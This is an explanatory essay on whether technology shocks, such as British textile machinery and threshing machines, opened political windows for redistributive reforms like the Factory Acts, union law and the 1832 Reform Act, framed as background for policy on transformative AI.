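# Have past technology shocks opened political windows for redistributing their gains?

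## What a technology shock, a political window and redistribution mean here

New technology has often raised economic output long before it raised most people's incomes. In Britain's industrial revolution, the standard example, output per worker grew from the late eighteenth century, but real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices) stagnated for decades. Wages began to rise in line with productivity after the middle of the nineteenth century, according to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). Since then governments have spread income more widely through pensions, income taxes, protections for trade unions and public funds that hold oil money. Did the new technologies make these reforms possible, or did the reforms come from wars, depressions and the spread of the vote?

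The answer bears on policy for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the strongest versions, it replaces all human labour. If past upheavals reliably led to redistribution, governments could wait for AI's effects before acting, but waiting would be unwise if reform came only where people had prepared for it, or only after a war.

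### The basic terms

A technology shock is a new technology, such as mechanical weaving, that changes within a generation what work is worth and who earns the income from production. Kishtainy writes that in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, many handloom weavers survived on collapsing wages and worked eighteen-hour days. Total output usually rises during a technology shock, so a country's average income can grow even while some workers' wages collapse.

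A political window is a limited period when a reform can become law, though it could not before and may not be able to later. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) cites an example from research on the sale of state companies, in which German reunification gave advocates of privatisation such a window. Any group that is ready can use a window, including one that wants the opposite of redistribution.

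A redistributive institution is a lasting rule or body that moves income, bargaining power or ownership towards people who would otherwise gain little, so a single emergency payment does not count. Disability insurance in the United States qualifies, although Congress created it for reasons unrelated to technological unemployment. According to Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, its growth became one of the most important responses to the long decline of factory jobs. They call this a passive response, meaning that an existing programme expands as more people qualify. An active response is one that a government makes because of the technology. Counting only the new laws that follow a shock would miss passive responses.

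Entrenchment means that those who gain first from a technology use their gains to fix rules in their favour. The large technology companies may be a present-day example. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports research that describes them as "super policy entrepreneurs" that draw officials' attention to some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have an older term, the policy monopoly, for a stable arrangement in which the same people control how the public understands an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Such influence becomes entrenchment only once the rules have changed and the change lasts.

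### Ways of sharing the gains

The British economist James Meade lectured on the problem in Stockholm in 1964. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he asked what would happen if automation made an hour's work extremely productive but nearly all the output went to a few property owners.

His arithmetic is simple. Let *q* be the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital and land. Take any rich group, and let *p* be its share of all income from property and *l* its share of all earnings. The group's share of total income is then

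*i* = *p* × (1 − *q*) + *l* × *q*

As labour's share of national income falls, the distribution of income depends more on who owns property. Meade estimated that in the United Kingdom in 1959, the top 5% of people by income received 66% of property income but only 17% of earnings. With a labour share of 85%, that gave them 24% of all income. If automation cut the labour share to 75%, they would get 29%, even if the distribution of property and earnings stayed the same. At a labour share of zero, they would get 66%.

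Meade considered several remedies, and they come down to bargaining power, taxes and transfers, and ownership.

Bargaining power means that unions or minimum-wage laws push pay above the market rate. Meade objected that employers then hire fewer people. If the higher wage covers only some industries, workers shut out of those industries compete for jobs in the others and drive pay there down further. If it covers every industry, some people have no work unless the country rations working hours.

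Taxes and transfers avoid that trouble, since wages can stay as low as full employment requires while the state tops up incomes. But Meade expected that really substantial equalisation would need tax rates high enough to discourage work, saving and risk-taking. Transfers also leave the ownership of property unchanged, so people without capital must still keep earning or qualifying for support. They lack the savings that would let them defy an employer or an official for a while.

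Changing who owns property changes who receives the income from it. Citizens can each hold a moderate amount of property, or the state can hold it for them, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the budget or to citizens. Meade thought economists had neglected ownership and wanted it studied much more closely.

Which of these has reduced inequality most depends partly on how each is counted. Blanchet, Chancel and Gethin (2022), in *Why is Europe More Equal than the United States?*, compiled incomes before and after tax for 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017. They concluded that taxes and transfers cannot explain why Europe is more equal, because the United States redistributes a larger share of national income to low-income groups than any European country does. The difference lies in incomes before tax, which they call "predistribution".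 Bozio, Garbinti and colleagues (2024), in *Predistribution versus Redistribution*, reached a similar conclusion when they compared France with the United States.

People's Policy Project's *The trouble with analyzing redistribution* (2022) points out that Blanchet and his co-authors count old-age, disability and unemployment benefits as income before tax. This may suit some purposes, but it treats the state pension, a central achievement of the welfare state, as a market outcome. For a history of reforms, it makes more sense to count both social insurance, as a transfer, and union law, as a change in bargaining power, as redistribution.

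Incomes can also rise without redistribution, because goods get cheaper or employers want more workers. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the benefit reaches buyers because competitors copy innovations and patents expire. The figure is an average across innovations, and drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the gain, while nobody can keep much from better weather forecasts. It also doesn't measure how the other 98% is spread. Lower prices do little for people who lose their income, such as weavers left without a wage when cloth became cheap.

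Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of technology on workers. Displacement, in which machines take over tasks, always lowers labour's share of the value produced and may lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. Reinstatement, in which a technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, raises both labour's share and the demand for labour. Kishtainy reads the record as showing that reinstatement grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century and through the twentieth, and that many recent computing technologies have tended towards automation. This complicates any history of reform, because wages that recover by themselves may weaken a campaign for redistribution, and a law passed during the recovery may be wrongly credited with raising them.

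### Kingdon's theory of windows

Discussions of political windows usually start with a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reached the US federal government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his policy window as an often brief opportunity to join three separate "streams" of activity.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a few of the many conditions they could attend to as problems they should act on. In the policy stream, researchers, civil servants and interest groups slowly develop proposals, which have to look workable and affordable and be acceptable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. In the politics stream, an election, a shift in public mood or a change in the balance of power gives those in office a reason to act.

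In Kingdon's account, unlike the textbook one, these things can happen in any order. Attention moves to the next problem faster than anyone can design a major reform from scratch, so the proposals that succeed have usually been around for years, with advocates waiting for a problem to attach them to. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them.

On this account, a technology shock supplies at most one of the three ingredients. Hardship in a trade may come to be seen as a public problem, but someone still has to draft a pension law and win a majority for it. Even dramatic events often fail to open a window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a crisis depends on context, including whether organised groups are already prepared to mobilise. Later researchers distinguished an agenda window, in which a problem is linked to a proposal,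 from a decision window, in which supporters have to overcome vetoes and find enough votes among the parties. The distinction is useful for studying reforms that advanced far but ultimately failed.

The theory has a serious weakness when applied to history. Cairney and Zahariadis call it a "flexible metaphor" and say that few of the studies it has inspired go into much depth or stay faithful to Kingdon's concepts. With hindsight, a historian can find all three streams behind any law that passed and conclude that there was no window whenever nothing passed. Avoiding this circular reasoning requires signs of a window that do not depend on the outcome. Signé lists some that researchers have proposed, such as a sudden change in social statistics, a proposal with tolerable costs, a governing party identified with the issue, and weak organised opposition.

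Kingdon also had an elected government in mind. Where most workers could not vote, public mood had to influence rulers in other ways. In the threat-of-revolution theory, for example, fear leads elites to share power when unrest makes a temporary concession unconvincing.

### Critical junctures

A political window concerns whether a reform can pass. Political scientists use the concept of critical junctures to discuss whether it then survives. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines these as relatively short periods in which there is a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect the outcome in question. Afterwards, the chosen arrangement reinforces itself and the alternatives become harder to adopt.

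One example of lock-in is the side of the road people drive on. After some years of uncertainty, Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Once everyone keeps right, nobody gains by keeping left. A pension scheme can become locked in by a similar process, as people plan their retirement around it and vote to protect it. A law passed during a political window has not become locked in this way if the next government repeals it.

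Capoccia and Kelemen add that a juncture must be brief compared with its effects, a condition that fits technology badly. A cause that builds up over decades may reach a tipping point, but that differs from a juncture because the outcome grew steadily more likely all along and no single moment of choice decided it. A machine that takes forty years to spread is a slow cause of this kind. If it leads to a juncture, something quicker probably intervenes, such as a strike wave, an election or a slump.

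Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. A technology shock could plausibly be a permissive condition, by weakening an old elite or discrediting an old system of poor relief, without determining whether the result is a pension, a police force or nothing.

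That would also explain why the same machines had different political consequences in different countries. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia describes the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's version of the idea, in which a large shock magnifies small differences between countries' institutions and sets the countries on separate paths.

### Four questions for every case

Historical episodes as unlike as English threshing and Norwegian oil become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

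1. What happened to incomes? Averages can hide the answer, so it matters which groups lost, by how much and for how long.
2. Who could press a claim? Votes, unions and the ability to stop production all count, and so does the power to frighten a government.
3. What did the government enact, and after what lag? The lag is the number of years between the spread of a technology and the enactment of a redistributive institution.
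4. Did the institution last, and what else could explain it?

The lag is hard to measure because it depends on the starting date. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830. Counting from the patent makes the lag about sixty years longer than counting from when steam made a difference to the economy. The technology's spread is the better starting point, since an invention that few firms use can hardly have changed what most people earn, but deciding when it had spread far enough always takes judgement.

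### Why cause is hard to establish

The world has had only a handful of technology shocks on this scale, and there are at least as many possible explanations for the reforms that followed, so several will fit the facts equally well. Overlapping events make these explanations harder to separate. Electricity spread through American industry in the same decades as the First World War and the Great Depression, either of which could have produced new taxes and benefits on its own. Employers also sometimes had their own reasons to want a reform.

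Histories of the welfare state are selective too. They describe the laws that passed and contain little about shocks that ruined a trade but led to no law, or bills that failed by a few votes. Looking only at the successes makes every technology shock seem to end in reform. Capoccia and Kelemen call the narrow failures "near misses" and warn that leaving them out biases the comparison.

A reform that follows a new technology may have origins that predate it. Capoccia, citing work by Thomas Ertman, dates demands for parliamentary reform in Britain to the mid-eighteenth century. Those demands rose and fell with economic distress for decades before Parliament acted in 1832.

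For some links in the chain, economists can separate cause from correlation with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects the outcome only by shifting the supposed cause. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains the method with a study of schooling by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger. Among American men born in the 1930s, each extra year of education was associated with about 7% higher earnings. That does not show that schooling raised their pay, because people who stay in school longer may already be more able or ambitious.

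Angrist and Krueger's outside factor was the date of birth. Pupils could leave school on reaching a set birthday, and all the children born in one calendar year had started on the same day, so those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. Nobody's ambition depends on being born in January. The calculation divides one gap by another:

effect of a year of school = (difference in earnings between the two birth groups) ÷ (difference in their years of schooling)

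The estimate was about 9%. It holds only for people whose behaviour the instrument changed, who in this case were those who left school as soon as the law let them. We can learn little from it about people who were always going to university. It also depends on the assumption that birth dates affect earnings only through schooling.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, apply the method to a technology shock. They use the share of heavy soil in English parishes to isolate the effect of threshing machines on the riots of the 1830s, and find that the machines were an important cause. The method depends on comparing many places, such as England's thousands of parishes, so it can't show why the country's one Parliament voted as it did. To explain the step from unrest to law, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend establishing who made the decision, which options were really available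 at the time, and how close those people came to choosing differently.

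## Textile machinery in Britain, 1770–1875

Spinning factories spread through the British cotton industry in the 1780s. Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors in 1833 and gave trade unions a secure legal footing only in 1871–75, almost ninety years after the factories spread. Between the 1780s and 1871, it refused weavers a minimum wage, repealed old laws that might have protected their pay, and for a time made machine-breaking punishable by death.

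### Spinning machines and the power loom

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Spinning changed first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. It took 2,000 hours with the spinning mule that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024).

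People who spun at home lost their work, and some rioted in 1779. But automating spinning raised the demand for weavers, because the cheap yarn had to be woven. Weaving was easy to learn, required little equipment and could be done at home, so thousands of former spinners took it up. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

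The power loom then automated weaving, and there was no further stage of production to absorb the weavers. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

Handloom weavers earned about 75 old pence a week in 1770 (240 pence made a pound sterling). Their pay peaked at 276 pence in 1805, fell to 99 by 1820 and was back at 75 in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week from 1806 to 1820. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

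The power loom can't explain all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, while factory pay barely moved, so the weavers must have borne the loss. Yet in 1813 there was only one power loom for every ninety or so handloom weavers. Much of the early fall probably came from overcrowding in a trade anyone could enter, and from wartime disruption to exports. The power loom then prevented pay from recovering.

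Few weavers could leave the handloom. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, many of them women and children, whom employers could pay less. Many handloom weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline because they had always set their own hours. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) gives the best-known estimates for the whole economy. In these estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

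The first pair of figures needs correcting. Crafts repeated the output calculation by the same method and got 39%. The 12% wage figure comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein's wage index, and using Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Wages still lagged well behind output, but the gap was smaller than in the popular version.

Allen explains the lag by a shortage of capital. New techniques made each worker more productive, which had much the same effect as adding workers, so there was too little capital for the labour available. Firms could not easily make do with less capital, because every new factory job required machinery as well as housing and streets in a growing town. Allen put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that when the cost of labour relative to capital changes by 10%, firms change their ratio of capital to labour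 by only about 2%.

Scarce capital earned high returns. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits grew from about a fifth of national income to over two fifths. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment depended on what capitalists and landowners saved. Allen estimated the relationship as

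investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

The formula gives an investment rate of 7.6% for 1800, when profits were 26% of income and rents 18%, and 9.7% for 1850, when profits were 42% and rents 10.5%. After decades of such investment, the capital stock caught up with the new technology, and higher productivity then raised wages too.

Population growth prolonged the pause in wage growth, since each additional worker needed equipment. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so it can't have been the whole cause.

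If, as he argues, high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, then taxing profits in 1810 to help weavers might have delayed the general rise in wages. However, his model doesn't include a government that could tax profits and invest the money itself.

### The dispute over living standards

Economic historians mostly disagree about when, rather than whether, workers gained from industrialisation. According to Econlib, an online economics library, pessimists date a marked improvement for workers to the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists date it to the 1810s or 1820s at the latest.

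Gregory Clark is the leading recent optimist. He estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, faster than output per worker. Much of the difference between his estimate and Feinstein's more pessimistic one comes from how he measures prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared the components of their price indices, built a new index from the better parts of each, and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. He also found that wage growth pauses even in Clark's series, though less severely. Clark's *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005) found no trend in building workers' real wages before 1800. Even on the optimistic view, then, the first decades of machine spinning did little to raise the typical wage.

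Crafts makes a more damaging objection to Allen, who measured wages by what they would buy in the shops. Calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing output per worker with the wage's cost to the employer, measured in terms of the goods produced. Allen could not do this because no good price index for total output existed when he wrote. The two measures of wages diverged because British manufactures such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on other things.

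Using a newer index of output prices, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44%. In Crafts's estimates, profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860 at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. If Crafts is right, the fall in labour's share that Allen's model explains did not happen. Crafts also stresses that there were few gains to share at first, since output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830.

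This research is now part of the debate about AI. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, in which its founder, Robert Atkinson, rejects the pessimistic account. He argues that wages did not take fifty years to rise, that war debts and bad harvests held incomes down, and that competition forced firms to pass their savings on to customers. His productivity figures match those ITIF (2020) took from Crafts.

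Atkinson is right that the evidence for a large transfer from workers to capitalists is weak, but Crafts's data offer little support for the view that workers did well. Average real earnings rose by 14% between 1770 and 1830, and Crafts calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating". Wage figures also leave out longer hours and the danger of living in industrial towns. Vickers and Ziebarth cite research suggesting that coal use accounts for a third of the extra mortality in British cities in the nineteenth century.

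### Petitions, machine-breaking and repression

Weavers had few ways to press a claim. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament of its own. Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could jail workers for up to three months if they joined together to raise wages. The 1800 Act also banned employers from combining, but the authorities did not enforce that ban, and factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbour's mill.

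The weavers first asked for a legal minimum wage. Their 1807 petition reportedly had 130,000 signatures. The House of Commons rejected the idea in May 1808, and soldiers broke up the protests that followed in Manchester. Further petitions in 1811 were refused on the grounds that Parliament should not interfere with a person's freedom to sell his labour on whatever terms he chose.

The workers who lost out to the new machinery ended up with less legal protection than they had started with. A statute of 1563 let English magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship in many trades, and Scottish magistrates had similar powers over pay. In 1812 weavers in Glasgow persuaded the courts to approve a list of wage rates, which employers refused to pay. The weavers went on strike, and the authorities jailed the leaders. Parliament repealed the wage-setting powers in 1813 and the apprenticeship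 rules in 1814, although far more people had petitioned to keep those rules than to abolish them.

Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking machines in 1811, and signed their threats with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The knitting frame was two centuries old, and the knitters complained about low pay, shoddy goods and employers who hired people without an apprenticeship. Elsewhere the Luddites did attack machines that replaced them. In Yorkshire, skilled finishers of woollen cloth destroyed shearing frames, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

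The government sent thousands of troops. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence, despite Lord Byron's objections in the House of Lords. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three for murdering a mill owner and the rest for attacking a mill or for robberies connected with the unrest. Parliament reduced the penalty for frame-breaking to transportation in 1814, then restored the death penalty in 1817.

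Weavers increasingly concluded that they needed a different Parliament. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged into the crowd. The Peterloo Massacre, as it became known, killed up to 18 people and led to more repression in the short term, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. This counts against a simple version of the threat-of-revolution theory, because the unrest frightened the government, but it had enough soldiers and a small enough electorate to respond with force.

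Unions gained some legal freedom in 1824, when the radical MP Joseph Hume and the tailor Francis Place won repeal of the Combination Acts. A wave of strikes followed, and in 1825 Parliament tightened the law again. Workers could still bargain together over wages and hours, but strikers could be prosecuted for vague offences such as "molesting" and "obstructing".

The main support for the poorest was the Old Poor Law, a system of parish relief dating from the reign of Elizabeth I. Vickers and Ziebarth note that it was designed for people hit by bad harvests and ended up supporting people whom machines had displaced. Parliament made relief much harsher in 1834.

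### The Factory Acts of 1833, 1844 and 1847

Laws of 1802 and 1819 had limited children's hours in cotton mills, but no professional inspectors enforced them. In the early 1830s northern textile workers formed "short-time committees" to demand a ten-hour day for everyone under eighteen. They expected adults to stop after ten hours too, because mills could hardly run without their younger workers. Their best-known allies were Tories, including the land agent Richard Oastler and the evangelical aristocrat Lord Ashley.

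The Whig government blocked Ashley's bill and passed its own in 1833, a year after the Reform Act gave the industrial towns seats in Parliament. The new law banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited the working day to nine hours for those aged nine to twelve and twelve hours for those aged thirteen to seventeen. It also required children to attend school for two hours a day and provided for four inspectors to cover the whole country. Mill owners could still use children in relays to keep adults at work for longer, which the short-time committees had wanted to prevent.

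In 1844 Robert Peel's Conservative government extended the twelve-hour limit to women, cut children's workday to about six and a half hours and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. During the debates the Commons voted for a ten-hour limit, then reversed itself after Peel threatened to resign.

Parliament passed the ten-hour day three years later, in 1847. John Fielden, a radical MP who owned cotton mills, introduced the bill, which covered women and people aged thirteen to seventeen. Politics had changed more than machinery since 1844. Peel had split his party in 1846 by repealing the Corn Laws, the tariffs that protected landowners' income from grain. He was now out of office, and many angry landowners were glad to vote for a law that hurt manufacturers. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that for most of the century factory owners clashed with workers more directly than the aristocracy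 did. A slump also helped the bill pass, because many mills were already working short hours and the law would cost them little at first.

The Acts gave workers shorter hours and safer conditions, and they raised hourly pay wherever weekly pay did not fall. Families lost some of their children's wages. Handloom weavers, who had lost most from the machinery, got nothing, because the Acts did not apply to work at home. Factory owners at first evaded the ten-hour limit by rotating workers in shifts, and a court accepted the practice in 1850. Parliament closed the loophole that year by fixing the hours between which women and young people could work, but in exchange it raised the weekday limit to ten and a half hours. It later extended factory regulation to other industries.

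### Union law, 1871–75

Unions could operate after 1825, but their legal position remained weak. In 1867 judges ruled that a union whose official had kept its money could not use the law protecting friendly societies' funds, because the union's purposes were in restraint of trade. The same year, the Second Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate and gave the vote to many working men in the towns. A royal commission was investigating the unions after violence against non-members in Sheffield. Union leaders used its hearings to present themselves as respectable managers of sickness and unemployment benefits, and sympathetic commissioners wrote a minority report that favoured legalisation.

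William Gladstone's Liberal government passed the Trade Union Act in 1871. Unions were no longer unlawful merely for restraining trade, and they could protect their funds. But a companion law exposed pickets to criminal punishment. The Trades Union Congress, a national body founded in 1868, campaigned against that law, and some union voters turned against the Liberals in the 1874 election.

Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives won the 1874 election and passed two further Acts in 1875. One allowed peaceful picketing and protected strikers from conspiracy charges for acts that would not be a crime if one person did them. The other made breach of an employment contract a civil matter for workers, as it already was for employers. Both parties now had reason to seek working men's votes, which they had not had when the weavers petitioned.

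These laws redistributed bargaining power and lasted, with some interruption. In 1901 the House of Lords, acting as the highest court, made unions liable for employers' losses during strikes, but Parliament reversed the effect of that ruling in 1906.

### New tasks and political power

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from technology only when it raises demand for their labour and they have enough power to claim part of the gains. They take the first condition from the economist David Ricardo and the second from the historian E. P. Thompson, author of *The Making of the English Working Class*.

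Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* admitting that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, although nobody has found a particular moment when it did. His revised view rests on the difference between average and marginal productivity. A factory that installs power looms produces more cloth per worker, which is average productivity. But the factory decides what to pay for one more worker by how much that worker would add to output, which is marginal productivity, and this may fall as machines take over the work.

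Automation can raise wages if it creates enough demand for workers in other jobs, as machine spinning did for weavers. New tasks for workers raise wages more reliably, but Acemoglu and Johnson find few such tasks before the railways of the 1830s and many only after 1850.

Thompson focuses on workers' control over their labour. Weavers at home chose when to work and sold cloth, while factory hands sold their time and worked under supervision. On this view, workers who could neither vote nor bargain together had no way to claim higher pay, even where their labour had become more valuable.

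The dates support the first condition better than the second. Real wages were rising steadily by the 1840s, more than twenty years before most urban working men could vote and about thirty before unions were secure. So political power can't have started the rise, though it plainly mattered for hours and safety. It may also have helped workers later, since real wages grew by 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900 while output per worker grew by 1.03%. But Allen's model, which includes neither unions nor voters, also reproduces the broad pattern of those years, though less exactly than for earlier decades.

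## Threshing machines, the Reform Act and the New Poor Law in England, 1830–1834

Petitions and machine-breaking won the handloom weavers nothing from Parliament. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England rioted against threshing machines in 1830, and within two years Parliament had overhauled the rules for electing the House of Commons, which had hardly changed in nearly two centuries. The labourers did not get the vote, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament restricted the poor relief that many of them depended on. Economists have used unusually detailed data to test whether the machines led to the riots and the riots to the reform. The evidence for the first link is much stronger than for the second.

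### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand with flails in barns during the winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and often broke down, but farmers adopted the machines faster after 1810. Caprettini and Voth estimate that a horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold. Women and boys could operate the machines, so the men who lost their winter work got no new skilled jobs.

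The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, after poor harvests, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters burned haystacks, demanded money and higher wages, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Many threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", a mythical leader like the Luddites' Ned Ludd. The army eventually suppressed the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the government commuted most of them.

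Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers to find out where the machines were. Advertisements for farms often mentioned a threshing machine, and manufacturers sometimes listed their customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys, then compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. After they adjusted for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other factors, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots.

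That figure could be wrong for several reasons. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Some unmeasured feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. The newspaper advertisements also leave out most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for a machine.

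Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Yet heavy soil had no clear relationship with unrest before 1830, spending on poor relief or the share of land under cereals as a whole. Other things equal, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.214 fewer riots and 0.033 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, so the estimated effect is

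0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots per recorded machine

This is more than eighteen times the plain estimate. Much of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, as they did in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, the true difference in machines was nine times larger and the effect was about 0.7 riots per machine. Random gaps in the records also push the plain estimate towards zero, as does any reluctance to install machines in parishes prone to unrest.

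Even so, 6.5 riots per machine looks too high as an average. The typical parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots. At 6.5 riots each, the machines would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than the actual total. Including unrecorded machines would not remove the discrepancy, because the estimated effect per machine would fall in proportion and the total would stay the same. The margin of error is wide, from about 3 to 10 riots per machine, and machines may have caused more riots in places where farmers' decisions to buy them depended on the soil. The estimates support the claim that machines caused a substantial part of the rioting, but we can't work out from them how many riots a typical machine caused.

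The link between machines and riots was stronger where labourers had fewer other sources of income. It was about three times as strong in the half of parishes farther from England's manufacturing centres as in the nearer half, where a labourer could more easily leave for a job in town. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning it into private fields. Families who had once kept a cow or some sheep on the common now had only their wages. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

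### The threat-of-revolution theory

Why would a riot lead the people in power to share it? The best-known answer is the theory that Acemoglu and Robinson published in 2000 and 2001. In its simplest form, society consists of a rich elite that rules and a poor majority that does not. Let *θ* be the share of national income that goes to the rich, and *μ* the share that a revolution would destroy. Without a revolution the poor have 1 − *θ*. If they revolt, they take whatever is left, 1 − *μ*. Revolt therefore pays when

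*θ* > *μ*

The rich can try to prevent it by promising to give the poor some of their income. But mass revolts are hard to organise, so the threat is usually temporary, and once it passes the rich have no reason to keep paying. The poor can foresee this. If the rich promise a share *t* of national income, and the poor think the chance of their keeping the promise is *p*, the offer prevents a revolt only if

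*p* × *t* ≥ *θ* − *μ*

Suppose national income is 100, the rich receive 50, and a revolution would destroy 30. The poor have 50 now and would have 70 after a revolution. The rich offer them 30 a year. If the poor were certain to get it, they would have 80 and no reason to revolt. If they think they have only a one in four chance of getting it, the offer is worth 7.5 to them, and their expected income of 57.5 is still less than the 70 they would have after a revolution. To choose the offer over revolt, they would have to believe the chance was at least two in three.

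Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves every year, and taking back the vote is harder than stopping a payment. If they vote for a transfer of 30, they have 80 and the rich keep 20 instead of losing everything.

A new technology can make revolt more attractive by raising the share of income that goes to the rich. Threshing machines plausibly did this in wheat-growing districts, although Crafts found no fall in labour's share of income for the country as a whole. The rich can respond by sharing power or by using force, and they will prefer force, as the government evidently did at Peterloo, if they would lose less by it.

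The theory fits 1832 awkwardly, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, suggest that existing voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. Such a reform could plausibly have reduced the danger, but giving the vote to shopkeepers does not commit anyone to redistributing income to farm labourers, and that commitment is central to the theory.

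### From the riots to the Reform Act

Before 1832, wealthy patrons effectively chose the members of Parliament for many small boroughs. Dunwich in Suffolk had lost most of its parishes to the sea, but its 232 inhabitants still had two members, while Birmingham and Leeds had none.

In November 1830, as the riots peaked, the Tory government fell and Earl Grey, who had favoured parliamentary reform for decades, formed a Whig one. He told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". This is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, but it is weak evidence of Grey's motives, because a politician trying to persuade frightened landowners would have said it whatever his motives were.

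The bill passed its first major vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) compares the votes of 466 English members with the protests in their counties and the petitions from their constituencies. Party explained most votes, but 45 members broke with their party, far more than the one-vote margin. Violence in the countryside had no detectable effect. Violence in towns appeared to increase support, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for petitions and peaceful meetings for reform, both of which made members more likely to vote for the bill. Self-interest also mattered. The bill created more county seats, which landowners could hope to influence, and county members were 27 percentage points more likely than others to support it.

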